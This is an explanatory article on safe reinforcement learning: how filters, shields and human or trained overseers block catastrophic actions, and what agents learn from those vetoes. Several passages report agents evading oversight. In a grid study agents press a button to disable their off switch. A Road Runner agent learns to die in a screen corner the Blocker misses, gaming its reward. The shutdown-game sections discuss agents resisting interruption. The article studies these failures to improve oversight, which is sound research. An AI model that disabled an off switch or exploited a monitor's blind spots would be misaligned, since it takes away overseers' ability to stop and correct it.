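# Do agents that are blocked from catastrophes learn why those actions were bad?

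## What blocking an action involves, and what learning why would mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a score for each. Where a wrong action could do real damage, engineers often add a filter, a person or program that checks each action before it takes effect and can block it. The agent then never sees the damage a blocked action would have done, so it is not obvious what, if anything, it learns about the danger.

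*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) compares a blocked agent to a learner driver supervised by an instructor. Three learners might each finish forty lessons without an accident because the instructor presses a second brake pedal whenever they approach a junction too fast. One may have learned that cars can appear from behind a hedge and that a car needs distance to stop. Another may have noticed only that the instructor brakes at junctions, and slows down there to avoid the jolt. A third may have come to treat the instructor's braking as part of how the car works, and no longer brake for junctions at all. Their accident records are identical, so an examiner could not use them to decide which learner is safe to drive alone.

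### Reinforcement learning in brief

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy world in which an agent moves around a grid of squares. The agent's state is the square it stands on, and an action is a step in some direction. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal square, −200 for stepping into a lava pit, and 0 for every other square. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In larger problems, the policy is usually a neural network.

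The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of all the rewards still to come. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and an agent that needs fifteen steps to earn a reward of 1 gets a return of 0.86.

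Many algorithms also keep an action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), which is the agent's estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. In the lava grid, the correct value is about −200 for a step into a pit and a little under 1 for a step towards the goal. An agent with correct action values can do well by picking the action with the highest value, without having learned what lava is or does. Agents that work this way are called "model-free". A "model-based" agent also learns a world model, which predicts what will happen next given a state and an action.

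Action values start as guesses, and the agent improves them through exploration, which means trying actions that do not yet look best. In a common method called epsilon-greedy, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one with some small probability.

### When one error is too many

Suppose the agent in the lava grid takes a random step one time in ten, in one of four directions. On a square beside a single lava pit, it has a 2.5% chance per step of walking in by accident, even if it already rates the lava as the worst choice. In 100 such steps, the chance of at least one fall is about 92%. A fall does no harm in a toy grid, but on a road even one such accident would be unacceptable.

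Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. An overseer can tolerate a car that crawls along while it learns, but not one that hits a pedestrian. Trial and error alone cannot prevent every catastrophe, because a model-free agent with no prior knowledge learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one.

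The errors also don't reliably stop after the first few. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross slippery ground beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Without a filter, the agent reached a reasonable score but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, made this difficulty a prominent topic in AI safety under the name "safe exploration". Discussion of risk in reinforcement learning goes back to at least the 1990s, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues. The 2016 paper describes the usual engineering fix, a fixed routine that takes over in dangerous situations, such as when a robot helicopter flies too close to the ground. This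 works when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which they probably can't do for an agent that runs a power grid. The two 2017 papers by Abel, Saunders and their colleagues replaced the fixed routine with a human overseer, and later had a program take over the overseer's job.

A separate line of work came from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves systems correct. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the filter, which they call a shield, before training begins. They start from a rough model of how the environment can behave and a safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the tank never overflows". The shield forbids every action after which the environment could force a violation.

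What the agent learns about the danger hardly matters in this tradition. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with no knowledge of the filter can reach the same long-run performance as one trained to account for the safety constraint, provided the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. An engineer who will never remove such a filter therefore does not need the agent to understand the danger. What the agent has learned becomes important when someone wants to remove the filter, or when the agent may meet a danger the filter does not cover.

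### Three ways of blocking

Filters differ in when they act and in what they let the agent see. The action the agent chose (the proposed action) may differ from the one that took place (the executed action).

Masking removes the forbidden actions from the list before the agent chooses. In the version Krasowski and colleagues describe for a finite list of actions, the filter sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest so that they again sum to one. The agent then proposes only permitted actions, which go through unchanged. It therefore never attempts a forbidden action or sees the reward or consequences of one.

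With replacement, the agent chooses freely, and the filter substitutes a safe action whenever the agent chooses a forbidden one. The substitute may be a fixed emergency manoeuvre, a random draw from the safe actions, or the safe action closest to the one proposed. The agent then sees the next state and the reward that followed from the substitute. Designs differ in whether they also tell the agent that its action was replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues pass the executed action back to the agent, but note that a shield works just as well on a learner that doesn't know about it.

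What the agent can learn from a blocked action depends on how the event is recorded. Suppose the driver presses the accelerator and the instructor brakes. The record might be "accelerated, and the car stopped safely", which makes accelerating look harmless. Or it might be "braked, and the car stopped safely", which is true but leaves out the accelerating. Krasowski and colleagues found both kinds of record in use.

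The remaining method is replacement with a penalty for blocked attempts, a negative reward that the agent receives whenever it proposes a forbidden action. Abel and colleagues illustrate it with the lava grid. When the agent tries to step right into a pit, the human overseer sends nothing to the environment, tells the agent that it is still on the same square, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent is then less likely to try that step again. It gets no sign that a person intervened, and its data would be the same if the grid had a wall there that carried a large penalty. The paper calls this "action pruning", but unlike with masking, the agent chooses the forbidden action before it is blocked. Saunders and colleagues use the same basic scheme, with a safe action in place of the blocked one.

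### Where a lesson could come from

If any of the three methods teaches the agent anything, it does so by vetoing actions. A veto only marks one action in one state as forbidden, without indicating what would have happened, how bad it would have been, or which features of the situation made the action bad.

A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows how much an agent can fail to learn from being blocked. The tank holds 100 litres. When its valve is open, water flows in at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve at any level above 93 litres, since six more litres could fill the tank. An agent that learns from these vetoes can learn the 93-litre threshold. That threshold is useless in a 200-litre tank, but an agent that understood the reason for it could immediately work out the new one,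 193 litres.

In the tank example, the shield can also block actions that would have done no harm. It has to assume the worst case, so it blocks the valve even when enough water would have drained out to prevent an overflow. Krasowski and colleagues make the general point that a filter with a guarantee may reject safe actions. An agent that copied such a filter perfectly would have learned where the filter intervenes, which is a somewhat larger region than the dangerous one.

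An agent can learn more about why an action is bad when the harm happens, but then the catastrophe hasn't been prevented. The agent that falls into the lava sees the state it ends up in as well as the −200, and if it has a world model, it can connect the two.

Simulated or imagined harm is meant to give an agent the experience of a catastrophe without the real damage. Abel and colleagues describe an agent that practises in a simulator while a human watches, and moves to the real environment when the human judges it ready. What the agent learns then depends on how accurate the simulator is, and Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate people accurately enough for many of the tasks where people could get hurt. An agent that has learned a good world model from safe experience may also be able to predict a disaster it has never been near, much as chemists avoid certain compounds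 to which no human has ever been exposed.

Finally, someone can state the reason. A learner told to "brake here, because the hedge hides the traffic" knows what to look for at the next hedge, provided it can use language and connect it to the road. *Concrete Problems* gives the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and could buy either a tiger or a book about them. Saunders and colleagues suggested that the overseer explain what caused a catastrophe as well as give yes-or-no verdicts, but they wanted to use the explanations to train the classifier that would replace the human overseer, not to train the agent.

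### Four tests in place of "learns why"

"The agent learns why the action was bad" is too vague to check. Four tests of rising difficulty can stand in for it.

The easiest test leaves the filter on and counts how often the agent still proposes the forbidden action. A falling count shows that the policy has learned something from the veto. The test is uninformative under masking, which removes the action from the agent's options, so the count is zero whatever the agent has learned.

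A harder test, called the filter-off test, is to run the trained agent without its filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports on a task with three agents moving among four obstacles. When the agents were trained with a filter by a standard algorithm and then run without it, they collided in 98.3% of episodes, so their good behaviour under the filter had been almost entirely due to the filter. Counting proposals cannot fully replace this test, because with the filter off a single bad action can carry the agent into states it never visited in training.

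Near transfer means avoiding a known hazard in a new place, such as the same lava on a different grid or a junction in another town. Murphy's survey makes a related distinction between handling new states within one environment and handling new environments, such as newly generated video game levels. An agent can pass the filter-off test and still fail at near transfer. In the collision task, a policy from a different algorithm collided in only 8.0% of episodes with the filter off and three agents present. With sixteen agents, it collided in every episode. Its training data contained no examples of near-collisions in a crowd.

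Far transfer means avoiding a kind of hazard never met in training. For example, a learner driver might meet black ice after lessons in which the instructor braked only for junctions and pedestrians. Those past interventions don't cover ice, so the driver has to rely on something more general, perhaps an understanding of what cars do when tyres lose their grip. *Concrete Problems* warned that agents can overfit to the particular catastrophes in their training environment, so it proposed a broad set of test worlds with "conceptually distinct pitfalls".

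An agent that stands still passes all four tests, so passing means little unless the agent also does its job. An agent that passes can also fail later, because neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which they lose what they have learned after examples of it stop appearing in training. Safe agents are especially prone to this because an agent that has learned to avoid the lava stops producing examples of lava. Saunders and colleagues blamed forgetting for an agent's repeated lapses in one of their Atari games. *FAITH* (2026), a method that trains the filter alongside the agent, keeps old unsafe and borderline steps in memory partly to guard against forgetting.

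Even far transfer is a test of avoidance, and an agent can avoid an action for poor reasons, such as a general reluctance to do anything unfamiliar. A further sign of understanding is that the agent can correctly predict the harm the forbidden action would cause. An agent that predicts the harm may still have no incentive to prevent it, but testing its predictions can distinguish between agents that behave the same way for different reasons. For example, the agent in the lava grid received a reward of −200 and stayed on the same square. If it builds an accurate world model from that experience, the model will predict that a step to the right leaves it where it is, with a reward of −200. The agent will then avoid the pit but have a false belief about what happens there.

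## What a blocked action can tell a learning algorithm

A delivery robot reaches a ledge, where it can go round or cut across. Going round earns +5. Cutting across sends the robot over the edge and earns −100. During training, a filter turns every "cut across" into "go round", so the robot never falls. Either choice ends the episode, so there are no later rewards, and the correct action values are 5 and −100.

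The agent starts with both values at 0. After each attempt, it shifts the value of the recorded action towards the reward it received:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the value of "go round" rises to 2.5 after the first trip and 3.75 after the second, and eventually settles at 5. The value of "cut" depends on how the training data represent a blocked attempt.

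### Five ways of training at the ledge

| Training arrangement | Data from choosing "cut" | Learned value of "cut" | Choice without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | None | 0 (the starting value) | Goes round |
| Replacement, recorded under the executed action | "Go round", +5 | 0 (the starting value) | Goes round |
| Replacement, recorded under the proposed action | "Cut", +5 | 5 | Could do either |
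| Replacement with a penalty of 100 | "Cut", −95 | −95 | Goes round |
| No filter | "Cut", −100 | −100 | Goes round |

Under masking, the agent can't choose "cut", so it never updates that action's value. It also never updates it when the filter replaces the action and the data record only the executed one, because each blocked attempt counts as another trip round. Both agents go round once the filter is gone, but only because their designer started the values at 0. Designers sometimes start values high to encourage an agent to try everything. If both values had started at 10, experience would have lowered "go round" to 5 and left "cut" at 10, and the agent would drive off the ledge at its first opportunity.

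These results hold exactly for an agent that stores a separate value for each action. In a neural network, the same weights produce the values of many actions, so training on "go round" also shifts the value of "cut", even though the agent has no data about cutting.

If the blocked attempt is recorded under the proposed action, the two actions get the same estimated value. The agent has learned that choosing "cut" leads to +5, which is true while the filter is on. Without the filter, its choice depends on how the software breaks ties. If rewards vary a little from trip to trip, chance decides which estimate is higher, and about half of the agents trained this way would cut across.

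Any penalty above zero would rank the two actions correctly. But the learned value of −95 is close to the true value of −100 only because the designer chose a penalty of 100. With a penalty of 1, the agent would learn a value of 4. It would still go round on an ordinary day, but if it learned that snow had lowered the reward for going round to −20, it would cut across.

Each way of recording a blocked action has a use. Krasowski and colleagues point out that "on-policy" algorithms should learn from actions chosen by their own current policy, which favours recording the proposed action. "Off-policy" algorithms such as Q-learning can also learn from actions that came from elsewhere, so recording the executed action suits them. Among the general-purpose replacement methods in their survey, six record the proposed action with a penalty, five record it without one, and two record the executed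 action. A designer can also store each blocked attempt twice, once as the proposed action with a penalty and once as the executed action with its successful result.

Masking has a similar effect on agents that have no action values. Many systems use policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the scores that determine how often the agent picks each action. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, each with a score of 1 and so a 25% chance of being picked. The agent tries the first action and earns a reward. Without a mask, the update raises the first score by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each. If the third action is masked, the first score rises by 0.67, the second and fourth fall by 0.33 each, and the third doesn't change.

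The update therefore raises the agent's preference for the forbidden action relative to the two permitted actions it hasn't tried. If the agent applied the update in full and someone then removed the mask, it would pick the forbidden action 23% of the time and each of those two 16% of the time.

### Two worlds with the same data

Even a better algorithm could not learn from blocked attempts whether the ledge is dangerous. In a second world, the ledge could be a safe shortcut that earns +50, with an overcautious filter that blocks every attempt to cross, just as in the first world. An agent in either world would see the same ledge, make the same attempts, go round and collect the same +5.

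A learning algorithm turns data, and perhaps some random numbers, into a policy. If it gets the same data in both worlds, it must produce the same policy, or the same odds of each policy if it uses random numbers. But the best policy is to go round in the first world and to cut across in the second, so no algorithm can find the best policy in both. More blocked attempts don't help, because none of them shows what the action would have done if it hadn't been blocked. Adding a penalty doesn't help either, since the agent would learn −95 in both worlds and avoid the shortcut in the second as strongly as the drop in the first.

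The agent won't necessarily cut across. An agent that always goes round is safe in both worlds and gives up only 45 points in the second. But its caution must come from something other than data about the drop, such as a low starting value, a penalty or a general rule against untried actions.

The argument also applies only to an agent with no other relevant data. An agent that has rolled off a kerb might generalise to ledges, and a world model learned from safe experience might predict the fall.

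A filter that blocks an action only some of the time may also let the agent collect the missing data. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, describes a robot with a faulty motor that must not turn right twice in a row. A similar rule stops an agent on a grid from stepping right twice in a row. Whether the agent can step right from a given square then depends on how it got there, so it can still try every action in every square. A stricter rule allows a step right only after two steps up, so the agent can never try that step in the bottom two rows. Chen's approach works when the danger lies in a sequence of actions, but at the ledge, cutting across is fatal however the robot arrived.

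### When the executed action is not the agent's choice

The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the action an agent chooses is the one that takes effect. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out what common algorithms learn when this is false. The usual model, a Markov decision process, consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the rewards and the discount γ. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds one more element:

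P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without a filter, it is the policy's probability of choosing a. At the ledge, the filter makes it 1 for "go round" and 0 for "cut", whatever the policy. The same notation can describe a damaged motor or a human who grabs the controls.

In this setting, Q-learning uses the following update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + (1/N)[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

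Here a is the executed action, s′ is the state it led to, and N is the number of times the agent has executed a in s. The "max" is the highest value among the actions a′ available in s′. The rule extends the one used at the ledge to tasks with more than one step, and its learning rate shrinks as the agent gains experience.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning converges to the correct values for a world in which nobody modifies actions, provided the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. It converges to these values because P_A doesn't appear in the update. An override changes which action the agent gets data about, but the data about that action are still accurate. The update also calculates the next state's value as if the agent will be free to take its best action there.

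A perfect filter breaks the theorem's condition, because the agent never executes "cut" and its count N stays at zero. Random exploration doesn't help, because the filter overrides exploratory attempts too. The theorem therefore doesn't support training an agent with a perfect filter and then removing it.

Suppose instead that the filter misses one attempt in a thousand. If the data record the executed action and training never ends, the agent will execute "cut" infinitely often and learn its true value of −100, but only from falls, which the filter was meant to prevent. If the data record the proposed action, the value of "cut" settles at 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 100 = 4.895. The agent then prefers going round by only about 0.1, because it has learned the value of cutting with the filter on.

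An untested value can also distort the agent's choices elsewhere. If "cut" keeps a starting value of 10 and γ is 0.9, the "max" in the update gives the step leading to the ledge a value of 9, when its true value is 4.5. Krasowski and colleagues fix this for masked agents by taking the maximum over permitted actions only. The step then gets the right value, though "cut" stays at 10.

Other algorithms respond differently to the same overrides. Langlois and Everitt tested four of them on a small grid where a bottle of whisky is on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time, and that action usually leads away from the goal.

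The Q-learning agent drank the whisky. Its update valued each later square as if the agent would be free to take the best action there, so the stumbling never lowered its estimates. Sarsa, which was tested in two versions, replaces the "max" in that update with the value of a particular next action. One version used the action that actually took effect, so its estimates included the stumbling, and it learned to avoid the bottle. The other used an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and it drank. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, varies whole policies and keeps those that get the most reward. It also avoided the bottle.

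In a second grid, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to the goal, and the agent could prevent this by pressing a button that disabled the off switch. The two agents that had correctly avoided the whisky pressed the button, while the two that had drunk it left the off switch alone. An algorithm either takes overrides into account or ignores them, and each approach led to the right behavior in one grid and the wrong behavior in the other.

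Designers can get both cases right by choosing what to record in each. If they record the drunk agent's steps under the actions it proposed, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the bottle. At the ledge, recording the proposed action makes "cut" look harmless, because the override improves the outcome.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) later clarified when the adaptation happens. An agent can't see whether someone will override the action it is choosing, but training can still shape its policy around overrides because it draws on many earlier episodes. Once training stops, the policy is usually fixed and no longer adapts when the effects of its actions change. If a robot's policy is fixed before the filter comes off, the robot will keep acting on the values in the table, even after its first fall.

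### Why an agent might be meant to ignore interruptions

Some researchers have tried to stop agents from learning from interventions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying boxes is then at most 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in and didn't mean the shutdowns as criticism.

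A robot that learns from interruptions might also learn to prevent them, for example by disabling its off switch. Orseau and Armstrong therefore wanted an agent that learns to behave as if it will never be interrupted again, however often people interrupt it. They called this property "safe interruptibility" and proved that Q-learning has it. Ordinary Sarsa does not, but a small change to its update gives it the property. They were unsure about methods that search directly over policies, which include the evolution strategy that pressed the button in Langlois and Everitt's grid.

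Their proof requires the agent to keep exploring, so interruptions can't be perfectly reliable. The stop button works only with some probability, which rises towards 1 over time. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that the button fails after t steps is a constant divided by the logarithm of t. With the constant set to 1, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant makes failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Occasional failures may be acceptable if the robot would only get wet, but not if it could fall off a ledge.

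Someone who wants an agent to learn from vetoes wants a blocked "cut" to look worse to the agent than it did before. Langlois and Everitt class a preference for actions that don't trigger a constraint as an "adversarial policy incentive". By that definition, a robot that stops proposing "cut" because it is penalized for blocked attempts has an adversarial incentive. The label points to a real risk, because such a penalty rewards the agent for anything that makes blocking less likely, including hiding from the overseer.

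The two aims are partly compatible, since Orseau and Armstrong also want an agent that behaves well when nobody is there to stop it. They assume that the designer has written a correct reward function and the agent will eventually receive the rewards it needs to learn from. In the ledge example, the reward function is also correct, but the agent never receives the −100.

One way to reconcile the aims is to teach the agent separately from interrupting it. In *Parenting* (2019), a human compares clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. In one test grid, the agent risked being frozen in place unless it pressed a button to remove the threat. An agent rewarded only for speed would learn to press it. After 50 comparisons from a human who never favoured clips of the agent dodging an interruption, the agent didn't press the button in any of 100 trials. In another grid, an agent trained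 with a supervisor present still behaved optimally in 96 of 100 trials after the supervisor left, and ran into a wall in the other four. This method relies on a human recognising bad behaviour from a clip, so the agent doesn't experience the harm itself.

### When a veto is evidence

The warehouse robot can't learn from its shutdowns whether the boxes are worth carrying, because rain is equally likely either way. But an overseer who stops an action because it is harmful gives the agent information about that action. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to satisfy a human's preferences but is unsure what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the human decide.

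Suppose a robot believes there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows the plan's true value will allow it when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two options and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. If the human switches the robot off, it can conclude that the plan was bad.

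A robot stopped by a lightning strike couldn't infer that its plan was bad, because lightning is equally likely to hit good and bad plans. To learn from a human's veto, the robot must also be uncertain about what the human wants. A standard Q-learning agent treats the rewards it receives as the definition of what it should pursue, so it has no beliefs about the human's wishes that a veto could change.

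Human overseers make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They also model a more competent human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to humans with limited rationality and finds that a robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

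Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how a robot could learn from being switched off. They treat it as a choice between two courses of events, one in which the robot stops and one in which it carries on as planned. If r is a possible reward function, the probability that the human stops the robot is

P(stop | r) = exp(β r(stop)) / [exp(β r(stop)) + exp(β r(continue))]

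The number β measures how reliably the human picks the better option. When β is 0, the human chooses at random, and mistakes become rarer as β grows. The robot multiplies this probability by the prior probability of r, does the same for every other possible reward function, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

The robot can use this formula to tell the two worlds apart at the ledge if a human decides when to block. A blocked robot goes round instead, for +5. With β at 0.05, the human would block "cut" 99.5% of the time if it were worth −100 and 9.5% of the time if it were worth +50. A robot that started out thinking the two worlds equally likely would be about 91% sure after one veto that it was in the dangerous one. The data are still the same in both worlds, so the robot can tell them apart only because it assumes something about when humans block actions. If that assumption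 is wrong, its conclusion may be wrong too.

How much a veto reveals also depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose that 5% of the actions an agent proposes are harmful, and the overseer stops 99% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 500 are harmful and the overseer stops 495 of them. The other 9,500 are harmless, and the overseer stops 190. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a blocked action is harmful is

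495 / (495 + 190) ≈ 72%

Before the veto, the probability that the action was harmful was 5%, so the agent has learned a lot. But if only 0.5% of proposals were harmful, only 20% of the actions the same overseer blocked would be harmful. The figure would be 21% if 5% of proposals were harmful but the overseer blocked 20% of harmless ones. A cautious overseer is good at preventing catastrophes, but each of its vetoes is weaker evidence that the blocked action was harmful.

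Repeated vetoes provide more evidence of harm if the overseer's mistakes are independent. In the original example, a second veto of the same action in the same situation would raise the probability of harm from 72% to 99%. A second veto from a program that always gives the same verdict in the same situation would add no information, because the program would repeat any mistake.

A veto is also weak evidence about what the harm would be. Suppose the 5% of proposals that are harmful consist of 3% that would send the robot over an edge and 2% that would knock stones onto people below, and the overseer is equally good at stopping both. After a veto, the probabilities rise to 43% and 29%. The first is still one and a half times the second, so the agent has learned that its action was probably bad but nothing about which harm was more likely. This matters because the next ledge may have a sturdy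 railing and a crowd underneath, which would make a fall less likely and falling stones more dangerous.

Jeon and colleagues call switching a robot off "a very sparse signal". If the human never makes mistakes, the robot can infer only that stopping was at least as good as carrying on, which is consistent with many different reward functions. The human may also have objected to something the robot would have done several steps later, and the robot can't tell which step from the shutdown alone. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" is much more informative, because it rules out every route that crosses the rug, including routes the robot had not planned to take.

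## Experiments with a human overseer and a trained Blocker

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn a video game without any catastrophes if a person blocked its worst actions. They mainly wanted to know whether blocking works, but some of their measurements also show what the agents learned from it.

Nothing that happens in an Atari game causes real harm, so the researchers chose one outcome in each of three games to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. An overseer can prevent any of these at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because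 the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about four and a half hours, watching a slowed-down game. The agent received a penalty for every blocked attempt. In Pong, a blocked action was always replaced with "up", and in Space Invaders with the agent's own move without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again. The researchers then trained a Blocker, a small image-recognition network, on the overseers' recorded decisions. They set its threshold low, so that it would block some safe actions rather than miss a dangerous one. The Blocker then replaced the humans for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed, with the same penalties.

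For comparison, one agent had no oversight. Another started under the human overseer but afterwards received only the penalties, and nothing blocked its actions.

The agent without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The blocked agent caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one per 200 frames without oversight to one per 10,000. The agent that received only penalties caused far fewer catastrophes than the one without oversight, but it never stopped causing them in any game. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. The blocked agent also learned faster and scored higher.

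### Why the Pong agent kept trying

After it had mastered Pong, the blocked agent still attempted the catastrophe about 0.012 times per episode, or roughly once every 80 episodes. There were two likely causes. The agent picked its actions at random, with probabilities set by its policy, so it would occasionally pick a bad one. It was also still learning, so its policy kept changing. Saunders and colleagues switched off the randomness and the learning in turn.

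| How the agent picked actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, weighted by the policy | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the top-ranked action | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, weighted by the policy | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the top-ranked action | 0 | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning raised the rate of attempted catastrophes more than sixfold. Stopping only the learning cut the rate by three quarters, and removing both brought it to zero. Most of the attempts therefore came from changes in the network, which points to catastrophic forgetting. The researchers also tracked the probability that a fully trained agent gave to a catastrophic action. It should have stayed near one in a billion, but it kept varying and at times reached 0.3.

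The agent's learning algorithm, A3C, updates the network every 20 steps and then discards those steps, so an agent that avoids the forbidden move soon has no penalties left to learn from. Later updates still change the weights that determine what it does near the bottom of the screen, and the probability of the forbidden move can rise until the agent tries it again. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders describes the same cycle in a self-driving car, which would have to run people over occasionally to remember that this is bad.

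Saunders and colleagues don't explain why the rate was highest for the agent that always took its top-ranked action. One possibility is that once the forbidden move had drifted to the top of the ranking, this agent made it every time, while the other made it only some of the time.

The blocked agent still forgot that the forbidden zone was bad, but it could relearn this from a blocked attempt, whereas the agent with penalties alone had to enter the zone. In the 2020 interview, Saunders hoped that a blocked agent would eventually stop proposing the blocked actions and be safe to deploy. The Pong result supports this only for an agent that has stopped learning, and even then the outcome may depend on when learning stops. A copy frozen when the probability was 0.3 would be much less safe than one frozen when it was one in a billion.

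These counts also come from an agent whose Blocker was still on. The researchers took them as an estimate of how many catastrophes the agent would have caused without the Blocker, but they did not test the agent with it off. Pong also can't show whether an agent learns why an action is bad, because the bottom of the screen is harmless in the ordinary game and the overseer's rule was the only reason to avoid it.

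### What Road Runner showed about the Blocker

In Road Runner, agents could raise their score by causing the catastrophe. Agents often learn to die on purpose at a precise moment so that they replay part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths stayed rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, deaths rose almost to the level of the agent without oversight, because the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote.

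That corner looks different from the rest of the screen, and Saunders and colleagues presumed that this was why the Blocker missed the deaths there. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Since correcting the existing labels helped so much, the Blocker's errors probably came partly from mislabelled frames and not only from unfamiliar scenery.

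The agent had not learned that dying was bad. It received a penalty only when the Blocker stopped it, so a death that the Blocker missed carried no penalty and led to a higher score.

The Blocker itself seems to have learned partly what danger usually looked like. Touching the coyote is fatal anywhere on the level, but a network can classify most training frames correctly by recognising the places where it usually happens. The Pong Blocker worked much better, stopping every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. But in Pong the catastrophe is simply a position of the paddle, so a Blocker can detect it by appearance alone. Unlike later studies, none of these tests moved a Blocker to an environment it had not seen.

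In Space Invaders, the agent learned to avoid the area where it had been blocked. It started each episode on the left of the screen, and after the human blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so nobody could tell whether it would have shot them. The Blocker also got no examples of those barriers. The researchers estimated that collecting enough would take 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right instead.

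### The cost of human labels

Saunders and colleagues estimated the overseer's working time with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic attempts the Blocker needs as training examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each such attempt. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

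0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

The total was low because a beginner kept trying the forbidden move. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds ≈ 111 days

of watching around the clock, for a rule as simple as "keep away from the bottom". The researchers also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms in which the agent can fall off ledges. An agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and a person would have needed at least a year to watch them.

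These figures describe the agents of 2017, which learned slowly. A faster learner would see the whole game sooner, but it would stop making mistakes sooner and leave the Blocker with fewer examples to learn from. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggested agents that deliberately seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them. They also suggested calling the person back only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region, which requires a reliable way to detect such regions.

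### Learning from a human takeover

When a driving instructor grabs the wheel, the learner gets more information than a veto would give, because the learner can see when the instructor stepped in and what the instructor did next. Since 2017, researchers in driving and robotics have developed several methods that use the timing of the intervention, the actions that follow it, or both.

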